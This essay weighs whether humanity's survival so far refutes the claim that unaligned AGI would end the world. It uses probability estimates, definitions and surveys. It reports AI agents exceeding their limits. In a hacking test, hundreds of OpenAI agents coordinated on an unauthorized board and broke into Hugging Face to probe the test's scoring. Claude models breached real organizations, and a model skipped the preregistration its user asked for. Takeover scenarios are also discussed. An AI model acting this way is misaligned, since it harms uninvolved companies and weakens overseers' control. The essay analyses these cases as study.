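On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

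Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" and observed that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, was more cautious than Musk. He said that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the next year will have great consequences, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

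If Musk is right, the thesis that Yudkowsky and Soares defend faces a serious problem, because somebody has built a superintelligence with current techniques and people are still alive. But one proof doesn't show that a system greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

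In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick reaches a more modest conclusion, that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. The model designed a small business that would have impressed him as the work of a team of his students. It also found a question in entrepreneurship research, gathered the data and wrote a paper estimating that company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

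AGI exists by the definition in *Nature*, and it nearly exists by Mollick's. ARC Prize doesn't think anyone has shown that AGI exists by ARC Prize's definition. The argument from survival can start from a weak definition, as long as its conclusion uses the same definition.

### Whether the existing systems are unaligned

Mollick also asked Fable to preregister its study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results. Fable instead kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. This may have been a mistake or a preference for finishing over following instructions, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Either way, Fable didn't do what the user wanted, and the harm was a slightly less trustworthy paper.

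Tests of hacking ability provide more worrying evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

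The agents were trying to understand the scoring better, a motive that involves no hatred of people or wish to rule them. But they did so at the expense of a company that had nothing to do with the test. No developer intended that, so the agents were unaligned by the definition used throughout this debate.

According to OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. This was a break-in at one company, very far from a catastrophe, but the delay is troubling because people can only switch off a system in time if they know what it is doing.

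Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar trouble at Anthropic, whose models broke into three real organizations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. These break-ins are weaker evidence of bad aims, because a model in a faulty test may mistake a real target for part of the exercise.

Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), a summary of reporting by Reuters, says that experts didn't see the year's incidents as machines developing a will of their own. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute was instead concerned that autonomous systems may pursue the goals people give them in unexpected ways. Her concern fits both the Hugging Face case and the standard argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume that a machine would rebel against its goal.

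The break-in at Hugging Face affected real computers whatever caused it, though imitation may explain why a model threatens somebody in a story. In the Daily Nous discussion, one commenter mentioned experiments in which AI systems had apparently tried to blackmail people, like those Anthropic reported in 2025. Another replied that a chatbot only produces text resembling the writing it learned from.

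The incident also gives some evidence on whether copies of a model go wrong independently or together. Roughly 58 percent of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, too many for random error to explain. About 500 didn't join, so copies don't always act together. Karnofsky assumes that copies cooperate when he argues that human-level AI could defeat humanity, and several hundred cooperated here without permission, though on a much smaller project.

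Developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI cites this as one sign that Astra is its most aligned model.

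This is a large improvement on one kind of failure, by the developer's own measurement. A score of zero doesn't show that a model would behave as well in situations the test leaves out. The next version seems to have been worse. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI could not give the model the aims it wanted.

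### How much survival proves

The universal claim is therefore false for AGI as the *Nature* article defines it. Systems of that ability exist, and some have been clearly unaligned, but humanity is still alive. Someone who rejects that definition can drop the word "AGI" and still conclude that a system can be as capable as the best models of 2026 and somewhat unaligned without ending the world.

Survival is much less informative about the default claim. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two views of current systems. On one, they had a 90 percent chance of ending the world by now. On the other, they had no chance of doing so. The probability of the deadly view, given that we have survived, is

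(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09.

Survival so far has cut the probability of the deadly view from 50 to 9 percent. But if that view is only about systems able to overpower humanity, and no such system has existed yet, then survival was certain on both views. The 0.1 in the formula becomes 1, and the probability stays at 50 percent. A record of harmless weak systems lowers it only if we have some reason to think stronger systems will behave like them.

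Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15 percent enrichment (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That uranium isn't weapons-grade, so nobody is in immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce some that is. The comparison explains well why AI that has been safe so far may not stay safe. But it also makes the danger look better understood than it is, because physicists can calculate what a bomb requires, while nobody can calculate how capable an AI must be to defeat humanity.

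The record of survival is also less reassuring because AI is improving so quickly. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and Astra reached at least 62.7 percent in September. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters in July expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. By the time people have lived safely with a model for a year, the strongest systems will be only a few weeks old and may be very different from it.

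Waiting can't settle the matter. People usually check a forecaster by setting a deadline and seeing what happens, but Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. He describes a project that has AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and learn from. The same forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Nobody can yet tell how good they are at predicting events of that size, but a rising or falling number of small disasters would at least be evidence about the larger ones. On that approach, the break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about the risk than the fact that we survived it.

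### When raising the threshold is fair

Defenders usually respond to the argument from survival by saying that they meant something stronger than today's models. Critics suspect a "motte-and-bailey" retreat, in which someone makes a bold claim, withdraws to a safer one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses people like Yudkowsky and Soares of once predicting that AI would develop malign intentions and now insisting that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions. The charge looks weak on this point, because Omohundro argued in 2008, long before the present systems existed, that the danger comes from the pursuit of goals and doesn't require malice.

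The date of a claim also helps in judging whether its threshold of ability was moved after Astra. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that some failures would appear only in a system that could defeat its makers, and his 2025 book with Soares is explicitly about superintelligence. When they say that Astra doesn't count, they are repeating what they had already published. They would be retreating if they had warned for years that human-level AGI would kill everyone and said only after Astra that they meant something far stronger.

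A threshold should also be recognizable before the disaster. If "able to overpower humanity" means whatever turns out to overpower humanity, no amount of safe experience could count against the claim. Defenders can avoid this by naming abilities in advance, such as running power stations and chip factories without people, and agreeing to worry less if unaligned systems acquire them and nothing terrible follows. Yudkowsky says the Riemann hypothesis was the result people most often named beforehand as a warning sign. But it was a sign that danger was near, so humanity's survival after the proof doesn't refute him. If several more such signs appeared over many years without disaster, it would be reasonable to trust them less.

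Bensinger took more risk of being proved wrong than most, because his prediction about STEM-level AGI covers a five-year period. The period starts once a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year. If a developer was in that position at the end of 2025, the period would end in 2030. People will disagree about the starting date, and his prediction allows for breakthroughs in alignment or coordination. But if the period passed without either, and unaligned systems of that kind were common and people were still in charge, he couldn't fairly defend the prediction by raising the threshold for what counts as STEM-level AGI.

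Critics can shift their definitions too. Someone might use the undemanding standard proposed in *Nature* to show that AGI has arrived, then conclude that AGI is safe. This extends the result to systems that meet much harder standards, but the experience of 2026 comes from models that people could still shut down, retrain or decline to release.

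## How the answer changes with the definition

The claim that an unaligned AGI would end the world depends not only on the system's ability but also on whether it pursues goals, whether those goals are bad for people, whether they lead it to seek power, and what happens to people if it takes control. A definition of AGI can include answers to some of these questions as well as a level of ability, and the more answers it includes, the more convincing the claim sounds.

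Each row of the table covers an unaligned system that meets one definition. The "could win" column shows whether the system could overpower people if it tried, and the last column shows whether people would then die or lose their future. "Guaranteed" means that the answer is "yes" by definition, "open" means that the definition doesn't settle the answer, and "doubtful" means that the definition covers systems for which the answer is probably "no". The bottom row is "misaligned prepotent AI", a term that Critch and Krueger (2020) use in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI whose deployment would create conditions that humans can't survive.

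| Definition | Has goals | Goals bad for people | Seeks power | Could win | Terrible for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence in *Nature* | Doubtful | Open | Doubtful | Doubtful | Open |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Open | Open | Open | Doubtful | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | Doubtful | Open |
| OpenAI's charter | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
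| Legg and Hutter, high score | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bensinger's STEM-level AGI | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Carlsmith's three properties | Guaranteed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Open | Open | Open | Guaranteed | Open |
| Misaligned prepotent AI | Open | Open | Open | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

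None of the definitions settles whether an AGI's goals would be bad. Most are based on ability, and "unaligned" adds only that the goals differ from the intended ones by some amount. The "doubtful" ratings under "Could win" are for a single system, and would change to "open" for hundreds of millions of coordinated copies.

Anyone who uses one of these definitions to argue that unaligned AGI would end the world needs evidence for each "open" entry the argument relies on. Only the definition in the bottom row makes the claim true without such evidence.

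### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave numerical estimates for most of these points. He estimated the chance that AI with his three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column shows the chance of catastrophe his figures imply if that premise and all the earlier ones are true.

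| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance of catastrophe if true so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 10% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
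| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying all six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 percent. Someone who assumes that the systems exist and are in demand can leave out the first two factors:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10 percent. If one also assumes that the systems seek power harmfully, only 0.40 × 0.95 remains, which is 38 percent. Assuming that they succeed as well leaves 95 percent. One person's figures can therefore support both "unaligned AGI probably wouldn't end the world" and "unaligned AGI almost certainly would", depending on how much the speaker packs into "unaligned AGI".

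The two 40 percent figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, since people can test it, limit its abilities and watch it. He also thought people might contain an AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

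He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He encourages readers to substitute their own figures. For example, companies now sell AI agents in large numbers, so a reader in 2026 might reasonably put the second premise well above 80 percent.

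The probability of the last premise depends on what "end the world" means. Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. If only extinction counts, and Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover replaces Carlsmith's 95 percent, the product of the premises' probabilities falls to about 1.4 percent.

### A staged estimate of 2.6 percent

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reached a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the stages in his reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Each is a chance of escape, on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

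- 10 percent that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
- 70 percent that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
- 70 percent that better alignment methods do.
- 60 percent that people notice AIs attempting something terrible, shut them down and ban them until alignment is solved.
- 20 percent that AI can't defeat humanity anyway.

A catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is

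0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Much of the blogger's apparent disagreement with the book comes from answering a different question. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence by anything like present methods, so the chances that nobody builds it or that people ban it in time don't count against their prediction. Harms objects to treating a possible ban as a reason for calm, since a ban is what MIRI is asking for. Without the stages for those two possibilities, the blogger's figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7 percent.

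If both attempts at alignment fail, the superintelligence is unaligned, and the same figures put the chance that it ends human control at 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If people also fail to shut it down, the chance is 80 percent. So nearly all of this self-described optimist's hope comes from the chance that people will align a superintelligence or shut it down.

### Whether multiplying stages understates the risk

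Harms's more general complaint is about what Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three ways to go wrong.

People may not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If ordinary training and the best new methods have both failed to align a superintelligence, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thinks, and the companies may be more reckless. Both would make a timely shutdown less likely.

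They may also forget that the result can come about in more than one way. Harms mentions people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage even though most others are aligned, and gradual disempowerment. The blogger counts misuse separately, at about 8 percent. Carlsmith says the product of his own probabilities is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two.

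The remaining problem is that people prefer moderate probabilities. Someone who has good reason to put each of six premises at 90 percent, but cautiously says 70, lowers the combined probability from 53 to 12 percent. A sceptic can lower it further by adding premises.

Dividing a question into parts can also push an estimate up. Harms imagines dividing the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a modest-sounding 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. The chance of dying at some point is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar mistake in adding up separate routes to an event. If someone lists ten routes to catastrophe that can't happen together and gives each 3 percent, the total is 30 percent, even if they would have given each only half a percent after thinking carefully.

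Kaufman defends the method. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who get through each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final number. Carlsmith partly checked his estimate by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

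The objection seems to be a good reason to distrust a figure like 2.6 percent, though it doesn't show what the right figure is. The stages are still useful for finding where two people disagree. Harms and the blogger, for example, disagree most about alignment. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that today's models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do real harm.

### Putting the disaster into the definition

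Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. They call prepotent AI "misaligned" if humans couldn't survive the change. By definition, then, deploying misaligned prepotent AI would kill everyone.

The definition is explicitly based on survival, and the term is useful for sorting scenarios. But a definition like this isn't evidence of how likely those scenarios are. Every fatal fall kills the climber by definition, but we can't work out from that how often climbers fall or how many falls are fatal.

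The overall risk has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe | someone builds it).

A more demanding definition of AGI lowers the chance that AGI will exist and raises the chance of catastrophe if it does. By Carlsmith's figures, there is a 52 percent chance that AI with his three properties will be both feasible and in demand, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if so. If the definition also requires that the AI seek power and do enormous damage, the chances are 13.5 percent and 38 percent. If it further requires that the AI disempower nearly everyone, the chance of such AI is 5.4 percent, and the result would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Multiplying the two chances gives about 5 percent under all three definitions, so a stricter definition leaves the overall risk the same and moves the uncertainty from what AI would do to whether such AI will exist.

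A definition that requires unstoppable power but not human deaths leaves open how likely people are to survive prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger point out that humans need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They expect an arbitrary prepotent AI to be deadly for the same reason that an arbitrary planet would be. But they add that developers won't pick one arbitrarily, and that the odds of survival depend on how much care people take. They don't estimate those odds.

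### Arguing without the word "AGI"

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is merely about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and state their views in other terms. If any of the original disagreement remains, the dispute is about more than words.

A critic might say that a machine that accurately imitates a petty thief is an unaligned AGI and wouldn't end the world. Someone who believes every unaligned AGI would end the world might reply that the machine isn't an AGI. They disagree only about the word "AGI", since both can agree that a machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult and a tendency to shoplift would leave humanity alive.

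The argument in *Nature* about whether current models are AGI is partly about what the term means, since both sides agree that the models score highly on tests and lack long-term goals. Even with a shared definition, they would disagree about how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations, which experiments could help to settle.

Barak and Yudkowsky can state almost all of their disagreement without using the term AGI. If companies used present methods to build systems that outperform any organization at research, engineering and strategy, Barak expects there would be many such systems, with most of the computing power on humanity's side. Yudkowsky expects those methods to give all of the systems aims that would be fatal to us.

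The answer also depends on what "doom" means. People often sum up their fears in a single number, p(doom), but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people mean different outcomes by "doom" and that there is no standard way to calculate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates ranging from zero for Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky, with Paul Christiano at about 50 percent. That is close to the probability Christiano gave for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, but he gave only 11 percent for most humans dying because of an AI takeover. Someone who reports a p(doom) of 11 percent might therefore agree with him completely and just be using "doom" in the narrower sense.

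### A survey with a fixed definition

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts using a fixed definition of AGI. He adapted Bensinger's STEM-level AGI but made it stricter, requiring systems to be better at scientific research than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent, or roughly ten people, worked on AI safety.

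They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
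| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought the warnings were exaggerated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent. None of these five statements contains the term "AGI", so the split can't be only a disagreement about that term, although people may have pictured different machines when they read "advanced". The three groups came fairly close to agreeing that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they were much further apart on whether people could still turn it off.

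Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 percent of his respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation). Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

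He also had participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. Their views hardly changed, and the small shift towards concern could have been due to chance. This counts a little against his explanation, though reading one short passage is very different from knowing a field. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the response rate was 10 percent and the survey included so few safety researchers.

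### Where experts' arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where opposing arguments diverge. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined their work. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

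The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and the models judged that 82 percent of these contradicted each other. The models then looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. On average, the roots divided as follows:

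| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% |
| What words mean | About 4% |

One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99 percent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AIs could repair the damage done by a bad one.

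The 4 percent figure may be too low. When one guest says that advanced AI will lack dangerous drives and another says that it will have them, they may be imagining different machines, but the models might classify this as a disagreement about causes. Speakers also left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. And podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts. Still, the figure would have to be many times higher for definitions to matter as much as causes and forecasts.

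This is to be expected from Carlsmith's arithmetic, because a new definition of AGI moves uncertainty between the steps of the argument without changing the total probability of catastrophe. If two people mean the same thing by "catastrophe" but one gives it a 5 percent chance and the other 95 percent, they must disagree about something besides the definition of AGI.

### Danger from AI that isn't AGI

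Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could threaten human survival without being AGI, or even reaching human level. They look for narrower abilities that might be enough by themselves to be deadly, rather than starting from superintelligence, because a system wouldn't need all the abilities in Bostrom's definition to be that dangerous.

One dangerous capability is *replication speed*. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to get past the immune system and copy itself faster than the body can respond. Machines that copied themselves and used up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene could be just as deadly with no more intelligence than a virus. Another capability is *social acumen*, the ability to talk nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust as a disaster that one man's speeches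 did much to bring about. They also list *technological autonomy*, the ability to outperform the world's best scientists and engineers working together, which is much closer to superintelligence.

The danger could also come from many systems together, or from systems without goals. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, whether they cooperate or compete, and say that a catastrophe could come from the way many of them interact. A swarm of self-copying machines could make the Earth unsurvivable even if it had no goals. The bottom row of the table of definitions therefore leaves goals and power-seeking open.

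They don't claim that any of this is likely, and in 2020 they thought the AI systems of the day posed no existential risk. The comparison with a virus also overlooks that a virus uses its host's cells to make copies, while a machine needs metals, chips, energy and factories. Software can spread much faster, but only across computers that already exist and that people keep running. An AI could therefore kill by replicating only if people had first built industries that run without them, or if it could make something that grows by itself, such as a germ.
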